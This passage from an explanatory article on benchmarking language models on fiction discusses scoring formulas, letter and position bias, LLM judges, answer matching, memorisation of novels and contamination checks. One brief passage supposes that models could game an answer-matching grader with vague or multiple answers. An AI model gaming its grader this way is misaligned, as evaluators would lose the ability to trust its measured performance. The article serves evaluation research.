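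The gain is meant to address a different problem from length. A model divides its probability among all the ways of saying the same thing. Asked what a man should use to submerge himself in water, it may give "bathtub" a high probability and "whirlpool bath" a low one, even if only the second is among the options. The problem is extreme in a novel, because Marta could refuse the money in thousands of different sentences, and the author's wording gets a tiny share of the probability.

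### How much the formula changes the score

Holtzman and colleagues compared the formulas on GPT-3, using the same model and the same items each time:

| Test | Total without the passage | Total | Mean | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze (2 options) | 51.9% | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| HellaSwag (4 options) | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The choice of formula changes the score by up to 5 points on Story Cloze and 24 on HellaSwag. The gain score on HellaSwag is probably low because GPT-3 gave the right ending the highest probability in 43.5% of the items even without the passage (first column), where chance is 25%. The gain subtracts this advantage, while the total and the mean keep it, so the gain may be the fairest of the three scores even though it is the lowest.

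On Story Cloze, the probabilities GPT-3 gave the endings without the story were almost useless for choosing the right one. So GPT-3 doesn't seem to have benefited much from right endings being more ordinary sentences. But right endings are also slightly longer, which lowers their total probabilities and could hide a small advantage.

Researchers usually choose the scoring formula by convention. *OLMES* (2024) is a proposed standard for such tests. On HellaSwag, it divides by the number of characters in the answer, partly because that formula gave the best scores, and on three other tests it uses the gain. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows the same assignments. A fixed rule makes results comparable, but a rule picked for its high scores may also leave an answer cue in place. For example, *OLMES* notes that some models scored slightly better on a yes/no test because "yes" has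 one more character than "no".

The choice of scoring method can also reverse a ranking of models. Qian and colleagues tested six small Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, on the same tasks in two ways. The first used likelihood scoring with plain totals and counted correct answers. The second used letters, averaged the probability of the right one, and combined the tasks differently. The two rankings agreed on the order of only 3 of the 15 pairs of models. Because the tests differed in several ways, the result doesn't show which difference mattered most. In their wider comparison, likelihood scoring suited small models better, and letter choice became more competitive as models grew.

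*Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) compared several formulas with letter choice and found that models' predictions were not robust to these variations. Using the extra formulas on a fiction test takes little computation, since the total and the mean come from the same run and the gain needs only one more short run per option. If the ranking of two models reverses when the formula changes, the test hasn't shown which is better.

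### Options one at a time or all together

The largest differences come from showing the options together. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compared the two methods on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama 3.1 70B scored 64% when it saw one option at a time and 93% when it saw them all.

Some of these questions make little sense with a single option. For example, whether a puppy "most likely has the greatest mass" depends on whether the alternatives are lizards or elephants. By GPT-4o's estimate, 31% of ARC Challenge questions are like this.

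Developers had switched methods without announcing it, so Borchmann repeated the tests with the options presented one at a time and all together to work out which method each developer had used. Meta reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, an apparent gain of 35 points. With the same method for both models, the gain was 7 points with separate options and 12 with all of them together. The method also changed rankings: Mixtral 8x7B scored 66% to Llama 3.1 70B's 64% with separate options, but 85% to its 93% with all of them together.

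Despite these results, a fiction test doesn't always need to show all the options. In a continuation item, the model has to predict what comes next, which is the task language models train on, and each option can be judged against the passage without the others. In *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, the published version of the study, Borchmann (2025) calls likelihood scoring a natural choice for LAMBADA and HellaSwag.

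Likelihood scoring also hides from the model any cues that come from comparing options, such as the nearly identical pair in the boat item. But people who take the test see every option, so a human ceiling is a fairer comparison for letter choice than for likelihood scoring.

### Preferences for letters and positions

Letter choice has its own problem, because some models prefer certain letters or positions whatever the options say. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a small model, Phi-3 mini. Asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, the model answered A, which was "heat". When the researchers rotated the options so that A was "electrical", then "solar", then "light", the model still answered A every time.

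They ran the same check on 41 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, across 12 tests that included HellaSwag. Each model answered every question once per rotation, so that each option appeared once under each letter. Two numbers describe the result. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes with the order. The *positional skew* measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. Multiplied together, they give exactly the unevenness of all the model's answers:

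unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The other questions can't contribute, because a model that sticks to one option picks each letter once as the option moves around.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option items in all four rotations. It picks the right option every time on 70 items, the same wrong option every time on 10, and whichever option is in position A on the other 20. The model would score 90% if every correct answer were at A, but 70% if every correct answer were at C. A real answer key spreads the correct options across positions, which makes the problem harder to see but doesn't remove it.

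In the experiment's tests with at least three options, moving the correct answers from a model's worst letter to its best raised accuracy by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Ok and colleagues compared two remedies. One uses a small sample of items to estimate how much the model favours each letter, then divides that preference out. The other presents each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities for each option.

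| Remedy | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Pairs of models that change places | Change in accuracy | Change in items always answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| Divide out the letter preference | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combine with the reverse order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

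The remedies make answers more consistent, but not always more accurate. The gain in correct answers from combining the two orders was smaller than the number of items it settled on a wrong option.

The problem seems much smaller in the best closed models. Ok and colleagues found no letter preference in GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna or GPT-5.6 Terra on 535 exam questions. Luna changed its answer 21.0% of the time when the options were reordered, compared with 16.8% when the same question was repeated in the same order. The other two models changed their answers about as often in either case.

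A test maker can't assume that position bias runs in any particular direction. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which uses questions about videos, finds that weak models tend to choose early options and that even frontier models choose the last one too rarely. By contrast, a system described in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions about research papers. Its developers couldn't tell from a single order whether it preferred the letter D or the last place in the list. They asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote, which corrected two answers on their development set.

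A biased answer key distorts scores further. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models that write multiple-choice questions put the correct answer at favoured letters and seldom at D. Qwen3 models favoured B in that study, so another model that favours B when answering would gain marks on a test they wrote. A test maker can prevent this by shuffling the options after writing them, or better, by testing the model on every rotation of the options and averaging the scores.

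Rotating the correct option through the letters doesn't remove cues in the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options to legal questions without the questions, and placed the correct option at each of the four letters in turn. A model that only followed a letter preference would average exactly 25%. GPT-5.6 had almost no letter preference but the largest advantage over chance, so it must have recognised something in the wording of the right answers.

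### Likelihood and free writing in Chronologic

*Chronologic*, the test of period writing, shows how much results can differ between two scoring methods. Underwood and colleagues scored open models by likelihood, using a per-token measure, and had a wider group that included closed models write their answers freely. The table gives scores on the gap-filling questions and on those that ask for a new passage or line of dialogue.

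| Model | Gap-filling, likelihood | Gap-filling, free writing | New passages, likelihood | New passages, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 13B (base version) | 39.5% | 1.5 | 24.9% | 12.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 7.3 | 9.5% | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8% | 19.1 | 8.8% | 20.2 |
| GPT-4o | | 35.0 | | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | | 91.0 | | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 93.0 | | 71.4 |

Talkie 1930, which was trained only on text written before 1931, scored highest under likelihood scoring. Talkie web, which is the same size but was trained on modern text, scored 18.2% on gap-filling. Qwen 2.5 72B has ten times as many parameters as the smallest model in the table but did hardly better on gap-filling, and both scored below chance because they assigned higher likelihoods to modern-sounding distractors.

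The gain formula might have helped the modern models here. They give an old-fashioned sentence a low probability with or without the question, so subtracting one log probability from the other should cancel part of the penalty for style. If the prompt without the question still named the source and its date, the remaining difference would depend more on the question.

The models' ranking changed completely in free writing. Talkie 1930 almost never filled a gap acceptably, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0. Likelihood scoring tests whether a model's probabilities resemble those of real writers in the period, while free writing tests whether it can produce one good answer, possibly after long reasoning.

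Underwood and colleagues decided against asking models to pick a letter because they suspected that recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. To test this, they took answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1 and asked the model that wrote each one to choose between it and the true answer. Reasoning models rejected their own answers 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

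Corrected for guessing, that is 42% to 68%, so the models were far from perfect even at recognition. When a model chose correctly, it may have detected that its own answer didn't fit the period or the speaker, or it may only have detected which of the two texts a machine wrote. Either way, a high score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that a model could have written the right option.

### A graded scale from pairwise comparisons

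When a model writes its own answer instead of choosing one, a judge has to score it. For 520 of the *Chronologic* questions, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which compared the model's answer with the true one, both unlabeled. The model passed if the judge preferred its answer or called a tie. In trials with known answers, this judge accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected about 4.2% of valid ones.

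The other 346 questions, which include every request for a new passage or line of dialogue, have no clear line between right and wrong. Underwood and colleagues built a scale for each of them:

1. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair of true answers and distractors, in both orders. It has a list of reasons for rejecting an answer to this question.
2. A program gives each answer a strength θ that fits the results, much as chess ratings fit the results of games.
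3. The judge compares the tested model's answer with each of the others, again in both orders, and the program estimates its strength.
4. A second formula turns the gap between that strength and the average strength of the true answers into a score from 0 to 1. An answer as strong as the average true answer gets 0.9.

Step 2 uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer i beats answer j is

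1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

One question, which isn't from fiction, asks how an American army engineer in 1861 would answer the suggestion that rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. The two true answers have strengths of +4.33 and +1.40. A distractor written by Claude Opus 5 has +1.34, one by Gemini 3.6 Flash has −1.61, and two passages from other books of the time have −2.33 and −3.12. Under the formula, the stronger true answer should beat the weaker one about 95% of the time, but the weaker one is only 0.06 above Claude's distractor.

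GPT-4o's answer beat both passages from other books but lost to both machine-written distractors. Its strength was −1.65, which gave it a score of 0.159. The judge doesn't record its reasons, but the answer may have lost because it suggests that smooth-bore guns will be needed only until rifled technology "matures further". The list for this question includes a warning against knowing too much about the future.

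This scale suits fiction better than a right-or-wrong verdict because it doesn't require a model to reproduce the author's idea. A continuation in which Marta hides the money could earn most of the marks if the judge thinks it fits the story nearly as well as the real one. Several distractors of different quality also give the scale steps between right and wrong.

The scale is only as good as the comparisons behind it, though. Six people judged 90 pairs of answers, two people to a pair, and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the scale 68.9% of the time. Underwood and colleagues deliberately chose many close pairs, so these figures understate the usual agreement. They estimate that when one model leads another by 10 points, a person will prefer its answer about 55% of the time, and they treat smaller leads as uncertain. By that standard, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are tied on new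 passages.

Using Claude models as judges also kept Anthropic's models out of the results, since testing them fairly would have required a different judge. Judges can also favor answers in certain positions, as test-takers can. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found this bias in every reward model it tested. Reward models score answers during the training of other models, and the accuracy of those tested varied by 2% to 28% depending on the position of the correct answer. Asking for every comparison in both orders, as *Chronologic* does, reduces this error but not a judge's preference for a particular style.

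### Answer matching

A judge has an easier task if it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend such a method, answer matching, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The tested model answers a question without seeing any options. A second model then sees the question, that answer and the correct one, and decides whether the two answers match.

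To compare methods, they had a small model answer difficult maths problems, whose answers a program can check reliably. They measured how well each method agreed with the program, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Likelihood scoring | 0.07 |
| Letter choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against the correct answer | 0.97 |
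| DeepSeek V3 matching against the correct answer | 0.98 |

A tiny model that was given the correct answer marked responses much better than a model hundreds of times larger that wasn't. On science and general exam questions, recent models matched responses to the correct answer about as reliably as human markers agreed with each other. When strong models judged without the correct answer, more than 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Likelihood scoring's poor results on maths problems don't carry over directly to fiction, because a continuation, unlike a maths problem, usually doesn't need working out.

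Removing the answer options also removes any cues they contain, while filtering the items may leave some cues behind. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, the cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Several models also moved significantly up or down the rankings when they had to write their own answers.

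Answer matching requires questions with a single correct answer, apart from differences in wording, and most continuation items don't have one. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their exam questions for this reason. "What does Marta do next?" would also fail, since a matcher comparing answers with the author's sentence would mark any other reasonable act as wrong. Most of the predicted endings in Sui and colleagues' experiment on *New Yorker* stories failed a similar check.

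A test maker could ask a narrower question, such as whose wishes will stop Marta from selling, but that would be a comprehension question and would give away part of the story. Models might also learn to exploit the matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once, which Chandak and colleagues didn't test. For example, a continuation in which Marta hesitates, thinks of her brother and looks at the money again could match almost anything.

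### Supplying a missing quotation

One fiction task takes free-form answers but doesn't need a judge to score them. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models the full text of a novel and a passage of literary criticism with a quotation from the novel removed, and asked them to find the missing quotation. The 292 items come from seven novels, including *Frankenstein* and *The Scarlet Letter*. A program checks that the answer comes from the book and measures its overlap with the real quotation, allowing for small differences in spelling and punctuation.

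In effect this is a multiple-choice test in which every passage in the novel is an option. The wrong options are the novelist's own text, so they contain no annotator artefacts, and there are so many that guessing is almost useless. The criticism can still contain cues to the answer. In 39 items the critic discusses the quotation's wording closely and often repeats parts of it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 80% of these right.

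Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7% on the full set of items, and DeepSeek-R1, the best open model, scored 29.1%. On a subset of 40 items, Gemini scored 62.5% and a person with a degree in English literature scored 55%, a difference of only three items. That person was one of the two researchers and had checked the items, so a new reader might do worse.

The scoring program makes mistakes that a human marker might not. Thai and Iyyer told models to quote no more than five sentences, but Gemini's answers averaged three times the length of the real quotation and GPT-4.1's nearly five times. The person's answers were also too long, at about twice the length. A longer extract is more likely to contain the right words, so the program may reward a model for quoting extra text when it is unsure.

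Accepting only the quotation the critic used also means that good alternatives are marked wrong. One critic describes how Elizabeth defends Justine at trial in *Frankenstein* and how the jury ignores her. Both Gemini and the human reader chose the sentence about the public's reaction to Elizabeth's speech. The critic had quoted Frankenstein's remark that he didn't notice the weather because his mind was busy with "scenes of evil and despair", so both answers counted as wrong.

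## When the model has already read the book

Most of the models that searched *Frankenstein* for missing quotations had probably seen the novel in training. Memory matters less in that task because the model is given the whole book. It matters more in a continuation test, where the correct answer is the text that comes next, and a model that remembers that text can choose it without following the story.

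How well a model must remember the book to answer correctly depends on where the distractors come from. In the boat item, option B is quoted word for word from the novel, while C and D were written for the test and appear nowhere else. A model trained on the novel only has to recognize B's wording. Likelihood scores reflect this exposure automatically, because training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it.

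Option A comes from a later page of the same novel, so it may be as familiar as B, and the model can't tell them apart by recognition alone. Recognition isn't enough in *CHAPTERBREAK* either, because all six openings come from one work and the model would have to remember which one follows the passage. Remembering the order is harder, but it is possible with a famous novel, and a plot summary from a study site may be enough to put six chapters in order.

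### Which novels models remember

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. They took 100 short passages from each book, each containing one character's name and no other names, and hid that name. In one passage, a man and his family go to the farm with baskets of seed-yams, hoes and machetes. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", the hero of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*. Nothing in these passages reveals the name to a reader who doesn't know the book. One of the researchers tried the task and got nothing right, and answering "Mary" every time scores 0.6%.

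| Kind of book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Some books scored far above these averages. GPT-4 supplied 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter novel and 72% in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. The oldest test of this kind takes all its sentences from Conan Doyle's Holmes books, so a recent model could fill in many of the missing words from memory.

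Fame explains much of the pattern. Chang and colleagues searched Google for exact ten-word strings from each book. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of results was 0.74 for books from before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Copyright keeps complete copies of newer novels off most sites, but readers post quotations on Goodreads, and study guides and quiz sites reproduce other passages. The researchers suspect that popularity accounts for both the number of results and GPT-4's memory of a book, since widely read books also appear more often in training data.

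They also found that BookCorpus, the source of LAMBADA, contains *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*, although LAMBADA's makers wanted unpublished novels. BERT, which trained on BookCorpus, correctly guessed 13% of the names in *Fifty Shades* and almost none in any other book.

It is less clear how much memory helps with other questions about a passage. When GPT-4 estimated the year a book first came out, its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. When it estimated how much time passes in a 250-word extract, its errors on the two groups did not differ significantly, and the difference disappeared when the top and bottom fifths were compared instead. A model that recognises *Emma* can recall its publication date, but the time that passes in an extract is probably not recorded anywhere.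 A continuation item is more like the date question, because its answer is in the book.

### Recognising the book without remembering the page

In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) repeated the experiment with freely available models and added 575 French books. Average scores were low, and most books scored close to zero. GPT-4 had averaged 6.8% on the English books, but the Mistral models averaged just under 1% and the other open models scored lower still. In both languages, models scored higher on books in the public domain than on those in copyright. CamemBERT, an older type of model trained specifically on French, scored highest on the French books.

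The study also found that a correct name doesn't prove that the model remembers the passage. Some Harry Potter extracts contained "Quidditch", "Muggles" or Hagrid's unmistakable speech, and the name-removal software had missed "Hogwarts" and "Voldemort". A model could recognise the series from these clues and guess Harry. In the English items, the main character was the right answer 29.5% of the time. The wrong answers also suggest guessing. On extracts from Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*, ChatGPT answered "Aragorn" four times, though that was never the right answer, and never answered "Melkor", which was right eight times.

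Zhang and colleagues suggest a stricter probe, in which the model sees ten tokens of a passage and must produce the next ten. Their baseline was an unpublished Chinese novel, which a young writer lent them and they translated by machine. ChatGPT's overlap with the real text was 0.005 on that novel and 0.038 on the least familiar of four published ones. The gap suggests that ChatGPT has memorized a little of even the least familiar published novel, though a machine translation is not a typical novel.

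A model that recognises the book can undermine a continuation test almost as much as one that has memorised the passage. If it identifies the boat story as a famous novel, it may pick the right continuation because it was trained on reviews that mention Marta keeping the boat.

### Whole novels in memory

Later studies measured how much of a book a model can reproduce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%.

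That requires an average probability of about 87% per token. In the earlier worked example, the better of Marta's two new sentences averaged about 6%. Under likelihood scoring, a distractor has almost no chance of outscoring a memorised sentence, however well it suits the scene.

Most models had memorised very little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. For 91% of the Harry Potter text, it would produce the exact words at least once in a hundred attempts. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.4%. An average over many books therefore doesn't show how much of any particular book a model has memorised.

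As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on four books published in 2025, after Llama's training ended. Only copyright notices and well-known quotations passed the threshold.

They also found that the model reproduces more memorised text when it is shown more of the preceding text. This weakens two of the safeguards that test makers rely on. A choices-only test removes the passage, so it can miss a memory that only the passage triggers. The gain formula subtracts each option's probability without the passage, so it counts recitation prompted by the passage as use of the story.

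Commercial models have also memorised books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three-quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of their attempts on books in copyright produced 10% of the text or less, although they had mainly chosen books that Llama was known to have memorised. A low figure doesn't show that a model hasn't memorised the text, because the model may have refused to continue, as GPT-4.1 did after the first chapter of Harry Potter. Companies train their models not to recite copyrighted books, but a multiple-choice item requires only a letter, so it is unlikely to trigger a refusal.

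### Turning the flaw into a detector

If a model can pick out text it has seen before, its choices may show what it trained on. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea using questions in the format of a choices-only test. Each question contains one passage copied from a book and three paraphrases by Claude 2, and the model has to pick the original.

The researchers took an average of 34 passages from each of 165 books and asked every question in all 24 possible orders to cancel out any preference for one letter. They then compared each "suspect" book from 2021 or earlier with books published in 2023 or later, which the models could not have seen. In the suspect books, ChatGPT chose the original 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 chose it 73% of the time. Ten people who tried a sample averaged 34%, where chance was 25%, and did better on the new books than the old. Some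 of them were not native speakers, and the older books had more formal prose, which may explain the difference.

Duarte and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well DE-COP separates old books from new ones. The AUC is roughly the chance that a random suspect book scores higher than a random new one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. DE-COP averaged 0.921 over five models. The paper claims a 9.6% improvement on the best earlier method, which scored 0.840. But the paper also tested a much simpler check, which compares the probability of a passage with that of the same passage in lower case. This check scored 0.900, so the real lead is about 2%. On GPT-3 the simple check did better than DE-COP, although the cost of GPT-3 had limited the DE-COP run to 70 books.

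There are other reasons for caution:

- The suspect books were mostly bestsellers, so a model may know their sentences from quotations online without having trained on the books themselves.
- The result depends on who writes the paraphrases. Claude's AUC was 0.948 with paraphrases by Claude and 0.884 with paraphrases by ChatGPT.
- *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises errors in the dataset and the computing time, which was about ten minutes per book for Llama 2 70B.

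### The O'Reilly books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied DE-COP to 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of computing manuals. Parts of each book are free online and the rest is behind a paywall. On the paywalled text, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.82, while GPT-4o Mini and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo were close to chance, at 0.56 and 0.54.

The GPT-4o figure of 0.82 is based on few books. After exclusions, 19 older books and 5 newer ones remained, which makes 95 pairs to compare, and the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two books that the researchers had classed as unseen turned out to be contaminated. Tim O'Reilly, one of the three authors, is also the publisher's chief executive. The paper discloses this and calls its results preliminary.

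The most useful result for makers of fiction tests is a side finding that GPT-4o still picked the human paragraph over three paraphrases 78% of the time on books published after its training ended. GPT-4o Mini managed 57% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 31%. GPT-4o could hardly have remembered most of these paragraphs, so it must have noticed that the paraphrases were machine-written. A model can therefore pass a continuation test with machine-written distractors by remembering the book or by recognizing the human style, and using a new book prevents only the first.

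The finding is also a problem for DE-COP, because Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once a model recognises 96% of unseen paragraphs, the method may no longer distinguish seen paragraphs from unseen ones.

### Dropping what the model can recite

One defence is to ask the model to continue each passage and discard the items where it reproduces the book. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, did this for a story-writing task based on Project Gutenberg books. They dropped a continuation if the model's output contained more than 5% of the continuation's 13-grams (runs of 13 words), or any run of 20 or more words from it. A 100-word continuation has 88 13-grams, so a copied stretch of 17 words is enough to remove it.

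Probing a model takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the training data. But the result applies only to that model, so a test maker has to repeat the probe for every new model, and either score the models on different items or keep only the items that all of them pass.

The filter also misses text that a model can recognise but not recite, which may be most of the text it can recognise. Duarte and colleagues tested ChatGPT both ways on the suspect books. It could complete about 1% of the passages from their opening words, but it picked out the original 72% of the time. A preference for human-written prose probably explains little of that difference, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did only slightly better than chance on new O'Reilly books.

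Memorised items distort results more in some tasks than in others. *StoryScope* (2026), a study of how machine-written stories differ from human ones, flagged 0.70% of its 50,672 comparisons for copying. Removing them moved the main result from 96.00 to 96.06 on a 100-point scale. But *StoryScope* trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of story apart, so remembering a sentence doesn't raise the score as it could on a multiple-choice test.

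*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, uses a broader check. Each of its six models takes five probes on every story:

- name the work after reading its first 300 words
- fill in a hidden name
- continue a 60-word extract exactly
- predict the ending from the title and a summary of the opening
- say whether it knows the story by its title, author and place of publication

The first and last probes can detect a model that has learned the story but can't reproduce its text. They also produce false alarms, so someone has to read every flagged case. In *ANIMASK*, every flag had another cause, such as an easily guessed name or the scene headings that scripts repeat.

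### Obscure books

Since fame predicts memory so well, a test maker can avoid famous books. Underwood and colleagues did this for *Chronologic*, then checked whether it had worked by hiding 60 names in 16 of the books they chose and asking four models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, to supply them. None of the 240 answers was right. GPT-4 got about 2% right on fiction from outside the US and UK, a rate that would have produced roughly five correct answers here.

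They then turned the probe into a multiple-choice test, in case the models could recognise names they couldn't produce. Across the 64 combinations of model and book, skill at choosing names had almost no correlation (−0.014) with scores on the benchmark questions. This check is the more convincing of the two because it tests for an effect on the scores themselves, but with only 64 points it could miss a modest one.

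A test maker who uses obscure books gives up the novels that readers most want to know about. A little-read book may also be little read because it is poorly constructed, with less in it for a solver to follow. Models can also become familiar with obscure books as libraries release their scans and companies train on them. Underwood and colleagues publish only a sample of their questions, but they accept that it is "too late" to keep a historical test truly secret. They recommend that researchers leave the source volumes out of the training data instead.

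### New books

The controls with books from 2025 suggest that a model can't recall a novel word for word if it was published after the model's training. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, used recent novels for a test called NoCha. Readers of 67 novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about them, each with one true claim and one false claim that differ as little as possible. The model gets the whole novel and judges whether each claim is true. The largest group of pairs requires evidence from across the whole book.

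Readers found the task easy, but GPT-4o, the best of ten models tested in 2024, got only 55.8% of the pairs right, and no open model beat chance. Those scores are now dated, but the design is still useful. The same kind of person wrote both claims in a pair, and neither claim is a sentence from the novel, so a model can't choose the true one because it has seen it before or because it sounds more like the novelist. Requiring a correct answer on both claims also stops a model from scoring well by calling everything true.

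NoCha's items cover what has already happened in the story, so they would have to be adapted for a continuation test. Readers could write two summaries of the next scene, one true and one false, that differ in a single event. But this would lose the main labor saving of continuation tests, which is that the author has already written the right answer.

New books are also in copyright, which limits what a test maker can publish, and they stay new only until the next model is trained. Someone must then buy more novels and pay people to read them. The contaminated O'Reilly books show that a recent publication date doesn't prove a model hasn't read a book.

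Keeping the answers secret is an easier precaution. Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) note in *LiteraryQA* that another test, NovelQA, withholds both its answers and the supporting evidence, so other researchers can't inspect them. This makes sense for questions written about a novel, but it does almost nothing for a continuation test, because anyone with a copy of the book has the answers.

### Changed names and commissioned stories

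Changing the names in a well-known novel is quick, and it defeats a model that relies on them. But many other details identify a book, as the Harry Potter extracts show. If Hagrid becomes Tom but still talks about Muggles, a model will recognise the book. Replacing the invented words and the dialect as well amounts to rewriting the novel. A sentence with only one name changed keeps nearly all of its memorised words, while a distractor written for the test has none. Every change must also be consistent across the passage and all the options, or the mismatch becomes a cue to the answer.

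If a test maker commissions new stories, no model will have seen them at first. The Story Cloze Test did this cheaply, but its stories were only five sentences long. A story of novel length would cost far more, and a test of long-range memory needs dozens of them. A possible compromise is for novelists to lend their drafts before publication, since Zhang and colleagues were able to borrow an unpublished manuscript. Either way, the stories can enter training data as soon as the test maker puts them online. The Story Cloze Test came out in 2016, so a current model may well have seen its stories and answers.

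### Models trained only on old books

A model trained on nothing later than 1930 can't have seen a modern discussion of a benchmark, but its training data may well include the novels themselves. Underwood and colleagues point out that developers of historical models use English texts from before 1931 because they are easy to obtain. The PG-19 books and Conan Doyle's Holmes stories all date from before 1931. An old novel may also take up a larger share of such a model's training data than of GPT-4's, because the older model's data includes no modern web text.

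This makes one result from *Chronologic* harder to interpret. Talkie 1930 scored highest under likelihood scoring, well ahead of the version trained on modern text. Its advantage may come from a better sense of period style, but it may also have seen some of the source books. The name-guessing check doesn't show whether it had, because the check was run on four other models.

Books published after 1930 don't help, because they fall outside what the model is meant to know. Changing the training data would work, but only the developer can do that. A test maker working alone would need period texts that nobody had digitised when the model was trained, such as letters or an unpublished novel held by a family or an archive, and would have to transcribe them by hand.
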